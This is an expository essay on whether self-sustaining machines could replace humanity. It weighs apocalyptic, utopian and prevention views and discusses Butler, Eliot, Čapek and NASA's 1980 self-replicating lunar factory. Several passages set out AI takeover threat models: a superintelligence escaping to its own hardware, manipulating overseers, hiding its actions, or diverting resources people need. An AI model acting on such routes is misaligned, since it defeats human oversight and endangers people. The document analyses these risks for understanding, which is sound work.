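# Will self-sustaining machines replace humanity? Utopian and apocalyptic hypotheses and the view that people will prevent it

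## The three hypotheses and what each must show

Machines would replace humanity if they took over the work people do, the power people hold, or the human species' place on Earth. Fiction writers raised this possibility before electronic computers existed. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the harms AI could do to whole societies, lists the English author Samuel Butler, who wrote a newspaper letter on the subject in 1863, and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play introduced the word "robot". Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, warned of it in 1951, and Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automatic control, did so in 1960.

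There are broadly three views about such machines. The apocalyptic hypothesis is that self-sustaining machines would end humanity, or end its control of its own future. The utopian hypothesis is that they would give people abundance and free them from necessary work. The prevention view is that humanity will see its replacement coming and act in time to stop it. All three are forecasts about the same sequence of events, and most of the disagreement is about which step will fail to happen.

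### Terms

Automation means using a machine for work that a person did before. Looms, cash dispensers and programs that write software are all examples, but people still have to build, power and repair them. Self-sustaining machines are machines that together can power, repair and replace themselves without human work. No single machine has to do all of this, since a robot that repairs power lines can rely on another that makes its spare parts.

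Machines can be self-sustaining to different degrees. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own materials, parts, energy and information that a machine system can supply. This measure was central to NASA's 1980 design for a factory that builds copies of itself. The extreme case for AI is called self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that, with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died.

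The displacement of humanity can mean three things. People can lose their work, when nobody will pay for anything they can do. They can lose control of decisions about the economy, the law or war. Or they can die out. People can lose their work without losing control. For example, a population living on dividends from automated factories may still vote, legislate and switch the factories off.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the graver losses into four: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI systems govern but may leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. They count the first three as failures to survive, but not loss of control on its own. Anyone comparing two estimates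 of the risk has to check which outcomes each one includes, because a narrower definition of doom gives a lower number.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Some writers also require it to exceed the combined intelligence of humanity. Neither definition requires the AI to maintain its own power supply or hardware, so a superintelligence could still depend on human technicians to keep its data centre running. Machines could also be self-sustaining without being cleverer than people. Cappelen and colleagues use "supernumerosity" for a danger of this second kind, in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability control weapons systems and large parts of the economy.

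### The apocalyptic argument

The apocalyptic hypothesis rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Machines come to do all work, including the work of making and repairing machines.
2. They then no longer need people.
3. Competition, indifference or neglect then pushes people aside.
4. People do not stop this, or cannot.

Step one requires machines to actually do both manual and intellectual work, not just be able to do it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI might become able to run power plants while people went on running them. If people then vanished, the machines might struggle to keep the grid up. Cotra expects companies to hand the work over quickly anyway, because automation would be faster and cheaper. Once they have, step two follows almost by definition, at least for labour. Machines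 might still depend on people as owners or lawmakers, but people would have to maintain that dependence deliberately.

Step three needs a reason why machines that can do without people would leave people worse off. One possible reason is competition, because a firm or an army that keeps humans in its decisions loses to one that does not. Another is indifference, where machines with goals of their own use up the land, energy or materials that people live on. A third is neglect, where governments and companies stop looking after people whose labour they no longer depend on.

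Other versions of the argument give more weight to goals and less to industry. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from the research project AI Impacts, includes the argument that people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and select the systems for competence, so that AI comes to direct the future against human interests. This argument does not depend on machines being able to repair themselves.

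How fast people would lose their place is a separate dispute. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes irreversible collapse. The two routes are compatible. One expert who answered questions from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, thought that extinction could come suddenly or gradually, and that such an outcome could be more likely than not. This expert had co-written work on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as the economy, the state and culture stop depending on them.

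The "cannot" and "do not" in step four are separate claims that need different evidence. "Cannot" means that the machines are too capable or too deeply embedded for anyone to shut down, while "do not" is a claim about politics and attention. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a class of AI systems that would lead to extinction even though humanity could prevent it at every point along the way. A working off-switch therefore does not by itself refute step four, because someone also has to use it.

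The conclusion needs all four steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that advanced intelligence, severe disruption and failed oversight are no substitute for explaining how a permanent catastrophe would come about. The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each calculated assuming that the earlier steps have come true. If each of the four steps has a probability of 80 percent, the conclusion has a probability of about 41 percent.

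Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive, and name four ways. Science could hit a barrier (a technical plateau), humanity could ban the research (a cultural plateau), powerful AI could have goals that keep it from destroying people (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals (oversight). Doom requires all four safeguards to fail. If each had a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the risk would be about 6 percent. If each had a 90 percent chance, the risk would be about 66 percent.

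They see it as an advantage that this framing puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk. The framing does change which claims seem to need defending, but the numbers must still be based on evidence about each safeguard. They have doubts about alignment, for instance, because they expect people and AI to compete for scarce resources and expect people to try to control the AI. A reader who finds those reasons weak will get a much lower estimate of the risk from the same model.

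### Which step each side rejects

Utopians need steps one and two to be true as much as pessimists do, because unlimited abundance requires machines that make machines. They reject step three, but they must explain why the output would still reach people who can no longer earn it by working.

Someone who holds the prevention view can accept steps one to three as a forecast of what happens if nobody acts, but rejects step four. For prevention to work, people must recognise the danger early, agree about it, and hold back while rivals have reasons to press on. Cappelen and colleagues raise all of these as difficulties for a ban, and add that it would have to last for thousands of years to count as survival in their sense.

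Sceptics reject earlier steps in the argument. One respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, rejected step one: "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Progress since then has weakened that objection for intellectual work, and sceptics now have a stronger case on the physical half of the step, which is mining, building and repair. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about step two in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra thinks machines that can do without people are close, while Lee thinks they may never arrive. But an argument that today's methods will stall may hold for decades without showing that such machines will never arrive in later centuries.

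Some people hold a view that fits none of these camps. They think it would be good for machines to take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence, which is called succession. They may accept every step of the apocalyptic argument and deny only that the outcome would be bad. They disagree with everyone else about what is worth preserving, so no discovery about robots or chip factories could settle the dispute.

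### Needing no people and harming people

Steps two and three can each be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a factory on the Moon digs its own ore, makes its own parts and builds copies of itself. It can run without people, and it harms no one as long as it stays there.

In the reverse case, suppose an AI system kills everyone tomorrow. AI Impacts has published an argument that the AI would probably not survive this. People run the power plants and replace their broken parts. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is tacit, meaning that engineers have learned it in practice but never written it down. The machines would therefore stop soon after the people died.

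How much independence matters therefore depends on the kind of displacement. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes how a small team he led looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. They found that extinction would be hard to bring about. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, get human help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep operating without human support. It would need this last ability because completing the extinction would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

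Humans could lose control to machines that are not self-sustaining. As Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence, AI systems might take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical tasks for them. Proof that machines need people for physical work would be strong evidence against a forecast of extinction, but much weaker evidence against a forecast of subjection.

### Three doctrines about AI's future

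*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of AI experts and executives into three groups. Under the dominance doctrine, the first state or company to build superintelligence gains an overwhelming advantage. AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead widens until nobody can close it, and the leader can then easily disarm its rivals. The doctrine assumes that the operators keep control of what they have built.

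The extinction doctrine shares most of this picture but drops that assumption. Its adherents make the four-step argument with superintelligence as the means, and they expect it to arrive before anyone knows how to make it reliably pursue its operators' goals. The system might escape to its own hardware or manipulate its overseers, or people might hand over decisions one at a time until they could not take them back. Since most goals require energy and materials, the AI would eventually divert resources that people need to live.

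The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over some or most human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply, but that states and markets will survive and people will still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. "Replacement" here means only displacement from work, and the doctrine's adherents range from those who expect more jobs to those who expect almost none.

Compared with the three hypotheses, the scheme usefully adds dominance, a future in which most of humanity loses control to other people who own the machines. It leaves out prevention, which the paper only recommends, in a closing call for urgent international coordination. That recommendation is unsurprising, since the paper's four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company.

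The paper classifies statements and does not count how many experts hold each doctrine, and many experts hedge. It cites Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, on a durable national lead, on a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, and for an essay about vast scientific and economic benefits. Amadori and colleagues also reproduce other estimates of the chance of catastrophe, including 0 percent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and above 95 percent from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

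### Where the reasoning parts

Such a wide gap might come from different facts, expectations or values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for its source in *Why They Disagree*, a paper first circulated in 2025 and since revised. They used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many technologists and scientists. Two language models separately extracted each guest's reasoning about AI risk, and a third merged the results. The models represented each argument as a conclusion with a chain of premises, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation.

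The corpus yielded 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral). The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as true contradictions. Within those pairs they found 12,761 "root" disagreements, meaning ones that would remain even if the two sides settled some other point.

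Causal claims made up 40 percent of the roots, compared with 29 percent of the premises in the arguments. Forecasts made up 26 percent of the roots and 11 percent of the premises, while facts about the present made up 19 percent of the roots and 39 percent of the premises. Values made up only 11 percent of the roots. On jobs, the subject of 120 conclusions in the corpus, forecasts accounted for nearly half the roots. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure.

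Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal stories on each side. They grouped these stories under their own questions, but several closely fit the four steps. The figures below are the numbers of causal chains and of speakers.

| Step | A pessimistic story | An optimistic story |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do all work | AI advances faster than safety and foresight (9 chains, 9 speakers) | No credible near-term path to superintelligence (10, 10) |
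| Machines stop needing people | AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them (7, 6) | AI cannot sustain itself without human infrastructure (1, 1) |
| People lose their place | Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity (14, 12) | AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to dominate (6, 5) |
| People do not stop it | Complacency and denial delay safety work (6, 6) | Human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk (4, 4) |

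Optimists and pessimists both discuss machines that are indifferent to humans and machines that succeed them. Pessimists fear machines whose goals have no place for people, while three speakers argued that advanced AIs might lose interest in humans and so leave them in peace. Four speakers saw hope in the possibility that machines could carry life and a human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died, but others found much the same forecast bleak.

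These numbers count what the guests of one podcast chose to talk about; they don't measure how good the arguments are. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, which supports the extraction but not the later sorting of disagreements, where language models also made the judgements. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months likewise traced their differences more to forecasts and causal models than to morals. The table has the least material on step two. In eight years of interviews, the catalogue records only one speaker who answered the fear of extinction by asking whether the machines could keep themselves running.

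## Samuel Butler's letter of 1863 and the stories that followed

Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate, sailed to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep. There he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and in December 1862 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published his dialogue explaining the theory. Darwin saw a copy and recommended it to an editor as clear and accurate. On 13 June 1863 *The Press* printed a letter from Butler headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints both. The letter is an early version of the argument that machines will displace humanity, although Butler expected them to keep people rather than kill them.

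### The argument of the letter

Butler begins by comparing machines with species. He writes that all machinery descends from the lever and has advanced to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time, far faster than animals or plants have changed. He therefore treats machines as a new kingdom of life. In his account, watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. The small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe was once a broad foot that kept the hot bowl from marking the table, and it survived as a rudimentary organ after smokers stopped needing it.

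Butler then claims that people are building their own successors. Engineers keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expects to do for machines what intellect has done for people. He predicts that, in the course of ages, humans will become the inferior race. This is the weakest part of the letter, because it extrapolates from a trend. Machines had improved quickly, but it does not follow that self-regulation will turn into intellect. Butler does have a reason to expect the improvements to continue, since people want each of them.

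Butler predicts that servitude will be comfortable. People will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and they will probably live better than they do now. The machines will treat them kindly because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. To illustrate this dependence, Butler imagines every animal in Britain dying while foreign trade stops. Many people would die too, and he thinks machines would suffer at least as badly if humanity disappeared.

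The machines' kindness therefore depends on their need for people. Butler says this need will last until machines develop reproductive organs of their own, and adds that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". In terms of the four-step argument, he denies for the present that machines can do without people, so he predicts a loss of control instead of extinction. Even the promise of comfort is doubtful, because a farmer who needs sheep has a reason to preserve the flock but not to spare any particular sheep.

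The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against machines. Butler says people should destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves humanity is already enslaved. That doesn't follow, because people could not give up farming without mass starvation, yet they are not enslaved to wheat. The objection does show that people depend on machines, and that dependence could keep them from switching off even a machine that did nothing to resist.

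### How far Butler meant it

Butler later disowned the theory. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called it "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had then put it into his novel *Erewhon* to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible. His concealed target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by the theologian Joseph Butler. Some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin, which he denied in the preface to the second edition. In another letter, he told Darwin that the new edition would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

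Butler wrote these denials while he was anxious not to offend Darwin, so he may have meant more than he admitted. He had also rewritten the piece twice, first for a London journal in 1865 and then for the novel, which he is unlikely to have done for a mere joke. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, calls him a satirist "captured by a serious thought", though Allen is mainly concerned with Butler's later books on heredity. Butler was probably joking about the war on machines but sincerely puzzled about what separates a machine from a living thing. Readers can judge the argument without knowing how seriously he took it.

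### How machines could reproduce

The narrator of Butler's *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872) crosses a mountain range and finds a country that has abolished advanced machinery. Three chapters consist mostly of extracts from *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do this. Its fictional author fears how fast machines are changing, not the machines that already exist. He argues that consciousness once arose on a planet that had none, so machines may develop it too, even though they have little of it now. He concludes that people should destroy the more advanced machines while they still can, even though those machines are harmless. This reasoning is too broad, because it would justify banning almost anything that improves quickly.

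An obvious objection to the treatise is that machines do not breed. Butler's fictional author answers that they breed through people, as some plants do through insects. A flower has a reproductive system even though a bee must carry its pollen. He adds that few creatures directly produce their own kind, since a butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, then a butterfly. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, highlights a further answer, that machines can reproduce collectively. Butler likens a complicated machine to a city or a society, and points out that other machines already make most machines. Similarly, only some members of an ant colony breed.

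The comparison with bees proves less than it seems to, because a bee only moves pollen, and the instructions for making the next flower are in the plant. The instructions for a Victorian steam engine were in drawings and in the heads of engineers, who also did much of the work of building it. The collective answer is stronger, because self-sustaining machines only have to replace themselves as a group. The mathematician John von Neumann later proved that a machine can in principle build a copy of itself from instructions that it carries. Butler had shown only that machines help to make machines. He did not try to answer the engineering question of how much of that work they could do without people.

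He did explain why people would go on helping. Owners profit from better machines, so they put labour and thought into improving them. In the treatise, machines are parasites that live on people's preference for material over spiritual interests. Machines also make a weak person nearly as capable as a strong one, so natural selection no longer favours strength, and the human body may waste away. In this account, people end up weaker through a long series of sensible purchases, without ever choosing to be displaced.

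### The Erewhonians' ban

The treatise eventually convinced the Erewhonians. Four or five centuries before the narrator's visit, they destroyed all machinery that had been in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reached by a series of compromises, and made further invention a crime. A civil war between machinists and anti-machinists lasted many years and is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists used machines to win it, because their professors insisted on every known improvement in the art of war, and they invented several new weapons during the fighting.

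In this story people do prevent machines from replacing them, and their ban lasts for centuries. Scholars later dig up the old machines and work out what each one was for, but nobody thinks of using them. The story also shows two difficulties with modern proposals to ban a technology. First, a side that gives up its best weapons is likely to lose to a side that keeps them, even when the war is about whether to give them up. Second, a ban is harder to keep without Erewhon's isolation. Erewhon lies behind mountains and has no mechanised neighbours, so its people can hunt with bows and do without gunpowder. At the end of the novel the narrator, back in England, plans to return by ship and carry the inhabitants off to work on Queensland's sugar plantations.

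### Machines as limbs

Butler had already argued the opposite case. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts") appeared in *The Press* on 29 July 1865. In it Butler says that an earlier correspondent of the paper (himself) was wrong to treat machines as living things and expect them to triumph. He argues that machines are extra limbs. In his account, an early ape picked up a stick, learned to walk upright with it and then found that it also worked as a lever. Since then people have added umbrellas, spectacles, and pocket-books that hold part of their memory. He calls a railway train a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once.

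On this view machines are part of humanity, so they can no more replace it than hands can. But they can divide it into rich and poor, which Butler says are now the real varieties of the human race, because only a rich man can attach a steamship to himself. He calls the Rothschilds, a banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen. If he is right, the danger is that some people will use machines to dominate others, as in the dominance doctrine.

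Butler came to find the idea that machines are extra human limbs more convincing than the idea that they are alive, though he found the second more amusing. Each idea fits different machines. A spade is like a limb because it does nothing until somebody picks it up, and its owner has to mend it when it breaks. The more a system of machines can power and repair itself, the less it resembles a limb, even if somebody still owns it.

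### George Eliot's unconscious successors

In 1879 the novelist George Eliot took up the subject in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a short chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. The narrator argues with a friend, Trost, who is confident that ours will one day be the best of all possible worlds. The narrator doubts it, and foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" from his *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* gives reasons to doubt this: Eliot had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, she knew Darwin, and her partner George Henry Lewes was writing about whether animals are machines.

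Eliot's version is sharper than Butler's about the order in which people lose their work. Machines first displace the less skilled and eventually the most highly skilled, until human intellect fades like a candle flame in sunlight. It is also sharper in making the machines unconscious. Butler's treatise spends pages on whether a steam engine or a potato might be conscious, as if machines would need minds to take over. Eliot's narrator suspects that consciousness is an "idle parasite" and that machines will do better without it.

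Whether the machines are conscious affects how we should judge the outcome. Eliot's narrator imagines a planet full of intricate activity, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". In *The Last Evolution* (1932), a story by the American writer John W. Campbell, the last two humans console themselves with the thought that machines are the children of humanity and will carry on. People who welcome succession usually have something like Campbell's machines in mind. If the successors were like Eliot's, the future could not go well for anyone, because no conscious being would be left.

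### *R.U.R.* and the order of events

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, is about machines that rebel too soon. Its robots are made of an artificial living material and look human. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, from the same history of self-reproducing machines, describes a factory where robots do most of the production and people hold only the senior posts. The managers keep the secret formula for the living material in a safe. One of the factory's scientists experiments with giving robots more human feelings, such as pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters and revolt. Human births have meanwhile collapsed for reasons the play does not explain, and the people besieged in the factory are the last on Earth.

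They plan to trade the formula for their lives, but Helena, the wife of the factory's director, has already burned it. The robots storm the building and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They order him to rediscover the formula, because they are wearing out and will die out too without it, but he can't. Čapek ends the play hopefully, with two robots falling in love and Alquist sending them into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

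The robots in the play could do nearly all the work of making more robots, but they lacked one essential document. They could have gone on without people indefinitely if they had copied it before the revolt, and the managers could have bargained with it if they had still had it. Neither happens, and the robots' dependence on people saves nobody. Dependence can deter an attack only if the attackers understand what they need and expect to lose it. Similarly, the argument that an AI which killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working is a reason to doubt that the machines would last, but it doesn't prove that they would never attack.

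Other writers put the events in a different order. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and rely on a single vast Machine for everything. The apparatus that mends the Machine falls into disrepair, and their civilization collapses. People have lost the ability to look after themselves before the Machine can keep itself going. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), machines stop needing human servicing before humanity dies out, so nothing holds the machines back. These plots can't show how likely any of the sequences is, but they do show that a forecast has to give the order of events as well as a list of abilities.

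*The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of the same history, finds that among these early writers only Čapek seriously considered whether people could control how robots reproduce. The locked safe is a more modest form of prevention than Butler's war on machines, because people keep the robots and withhold one thing the robots would need to multiply. It fails in the play, but it would not require anyone to go back to the Stone Age.

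### Testing the evolutionary analogy

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring tend to inherit the differences, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Butler understood this well. In the 1862 dialogue he gave the example of the cats that European settlers had brought to New Zealand. They multiplied while quail were plentiful, and when food ran short the weaker and less cunning cats would starve. Since kittens differ slightly and take after their parents, the survivors' advantages would build up over generations.

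Machines can meet all three conditions in different ways:

| Machines | Variation | Inheritance | What decides which designs spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and steam engines in 1863 | Makers alter the design | Makers copy drawings and earlier models | Buyers |
| The robots in *R.U.R.* | A scientist alters some of them | None from robot to robot; the factory follows a formula | The factory's managers |
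| Alfred Marshall's imagined machine (c. 1867) | Accidental differences between copies | Machines build others like themselves | How well each machine finds fuel |
| The robot crabs in Anatoly Dneprov's story (1958) | Differences between copies | Crabs build more crabs | Competition between crabs for metal |

The watches and engines did evolve in a loose sense, but people selected them, as breeders select sheep. Butler says in the letter that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals. The American botanist Asa Gray had made a similar comparison in 1860. Boatbuilders try out small changes and keep the best, and "if boats could engender", Gray wrote, they would pass the changes on as cattle do. Boats cannot reproduce, so the changes that spread are the ones boatbuilders and their customers like. Breeding sheep for wool does not make them better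 at escaping farmers' control. As long as people choose what to build, the analogy supports Butler's claim that machines will keep changing but gives little support to his claim that they will end up in charge.

However, people do not choose as one body. When firms and armies compete, the designs that spread benefit the buyer but may harm everybody else, as the Erewhonians found with their new weapons. This can happen even if no machine has an interest in pushing people aside.

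The analogy becomes much closer once machines copy themselves without anyone choosing among the copies. Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, described this case in a paper for a Cambridge discussion club. His machine makes others like itself, with accidental differences. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel last longest, and natural selection works on them as it does on animals. In Dneprov's story "Crabs on the Island", an inventor hoping to breed better weapons releases a self-copying robot on a desert island, with metal for its descendants to compete over. Eventually a large crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth. Competition had favoured crabs that were good at getting metal, whether or not they were a danger to him.

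Machines could also change in ways that no animal can. According to *The Next Evolution*, a machine might copy everything it had learned into its offspring, or deliberately design a better successor instead of relying on chance. In his later books, as Allen explains, Butler rejected Darwin's reliance on chance variation and argued that creatures change through need and effort, or "cunning". He was wrong about animals, but his theory describes engineering rather well. Designed improvements can arrive far faster than random ones, so a machine lineage that fails the strict Darwinian test could still outpace people.

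A takeover does not have to come from evolution either. Čapek's robots did not reproduce or pass on traits themselves when they revolted. A scientist had changed their design, and the factory had built enough of them for the change to be fatal.

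## NASA's 1980 design for a factory that builds copies of itself

In the summer of 1980 NASA, the American space agency, brought together engineers and scientists to study how it could use more automation in space. Four of them designed a factory that would land on the Moon, dig up soil and use it to build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design and gives rough masses and power needs for each part. The design was an attempt to answer the engineering question Butler did not address, which is how far machines could copy themselves without people.

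### Von Neumann and the endless description

The team started from the work of John von Neumann, who had outlined a self-reproducing machine by 1948. He adapted Alan Turing's universal computing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, von Neumann's version would act on the same materials it was made of, so its output could be another machine.

Many people thought a machine could not build a copy of itself. Some argued that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as an assembly line does when it makes cars. Others argued that a machine would need a description of itself to build the copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

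Von Neumann's answer was to use the description in two different ways. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller that runs the other two. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* compares the controller to an operating system. The tape describes these three devices but does not describe itself. Reproduction then takes three steps:

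1. The constructor follows the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and switches it on.

The new machine now has everything the old one had, including a tape. This avoids the endless series, because a copier can duplicate a tape without a description of it. Living cells do the same with their DNA, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the next cell.

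Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes the "kinematic" version, in which the machine has moving parts. It floats on an endless lake among loose switches, girders, sensors, artificial hands, and tools for cutting and joining. The machine picks up the parts it needs and assembles them, following the instructions on its tape. The tape is a zigzag of girders, in which a corner with an extra girder sticking out stands for a one and a bare corner stands for a zero.

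Von Neumann only sketched this version. His rigorous proof is about an abstract grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states, where a pattern builds a copy of itself in the empty cells nearby. Burks, who edited and completed the unfinished manuscript, thought the moving parts added complications without revealing much about physics or logic.

The proof refutes the claim that self-reproduction is a contradiction. But it doesn't explain where the parts come from, because it assumes a lake that never runs out of finished switches and sensors. Freitas and Gilbreath show how much this matters with a row of identical robots that each lack only a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which starts working, so in a sense the first robot has reproduced. But nearly all the work went into making the robots beforehand, and a machine that starts from soil has to do that work itself.

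The factory also has to repair itself. In the discussion after his lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann said that people could certainly design machines that repair themselves under suitable conditions. He added that injured tissue tends to heal but most industrial materials do not, and he attributed this to the immature technology of the time.

### How the lunar factory came about

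NASA was interested in self-copying factories because sending heavy equipment into space is expensive. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1979 workshop that considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, while one that built more factories first would take less than 20.

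NASA's head, Robert Frosch, promoted the idea in a speech that September and said the technology was already available. The leaders of the 1980 study nevertheless planned to avoid fully self-replicating systems, which were controversial. Frosch visited in the third week and insisted that somebody examine them. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen then broke away to form their own team. Three of them had already published on replicating machines, so the designers knew the idea well and already believed in it.

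### The 100-ton seed

The team called the initial package a seed and set its mass at 100 tons, partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much and partly because some of the chemical equipment would not work efficiently if it were much smaller. Once unpacked, the seed would form a disc 120 metres across and grow outward from its edge.

| Part of the seed | What it does | Estimated mass (tons) |
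|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Let mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Five paving robots | Melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Separates minerals and extracts elements | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Fabrication plant | Casts and cuts parts, and makes electronics | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly and repair | Stores parts, puts machines together and mends them | 6.1 to 7.2 |
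| Central computer | Schedules and controls the work | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Covers the factory and powers it | 22 |

The robots would spend a year paving the site and unpacking the factory. It would then make 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for one copy. The factory would need about 1.7 megawatts, although estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5. The chemical plant would use most of this, while the central computer would need only 37 kilowatts.

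The ranges in the table are wide. The heaviest estimate for the fabrication plant, which would have to make the electronics, is about 150 times the lightest. The team called its numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. "Consistent plan" would be a fairer description, because the team built nothing and assumed that each subsystem would work.

People could also help run the factory. Freitas and Zachary (1981), describing the same seed, point out that workers on Earth could steer the machines by remote control, or that the computer could handle routine work under human supervision. The team studied the fully autonomous version because it was the hardest. In the supervised versions, the machines could still multiply, but only while someone kept sending instructions.

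### Closure

A factory has complete closure if it can supply everything needed to make another factory like itself. It does not have to be sealed off from its surroundings, since sunlight and soil can keep flowing in as long as the machines collect them without help. The team asked about closure in four areas:

- **Matter:** can the factory extract and process every material it contains?
- **Parts:** can it make every component from those materials, including the components of the machines that make components?
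- **Energy:** can it generate enough power, in a usable form, to build a copy as well as run itself?
- **Information:** can it direct all the work, including repairs, without outside control?

Freitas and Gilbreath count parts as matter, but it helps to consider the two separately, because a factory can have plenty of silicon and still be unable to make a computer chip. A factory must also make enough of each part quickly enough. One that can make every component but needs 50 years to make enough motors would wear out before it finished a copy.

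Parts closure has a problem similar to the endless description. A factory needs a machine to make ball bearings, and that machine contains parts that may need further machines. The team argues that the list ends if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to make it. If the average is one half, a design with 1,000 parts needs 500 more, which need 250 more, and the total approaches 2,000, but if the average is one or higher, the list never ends.

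Together, the world's factories make all the machines they use, so a closed set of machines exists, but it is enormous and has people working in it. The team said that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. The 100-ton figure is therefore a design target, and no one has shown that a complete set of machines can fit within it.

#### A worked example with iron and copper

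The team did calculate closure for chemical elements. For each element, they calculated the tons of soil needed per ton of machinery by dividing the element's share of the machinery by its share of the soil, and then by the efficiency of extraction, which they set at 93 percent.

Suppose a machine is half iron and 1 percent copper. The lunar soil in the NASA study's data is 13.2 percent iron, so a ton of machine needs 0.5 ÷ (0.132 × 0.93), or about 4 tons of soil, for its iron. The soil has only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so the same calculation gives about 750 tons of soil for the copper. A factory that processed 45 tons of soil per ton of machine would recover only 6 percent of the copper it needed.

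A designer can import the copper, dig far more soil or substitute another material. The lunar design uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt because both are plentiful on the Moon. The fewer elements a machine contains, the easier closure becomes. The team estimated that its own factory, with 18 elements, could reach full closure of materials by processing 45 tons of soil per ton of output. A factory using the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would need 2,984 tons of soil per ton of output.

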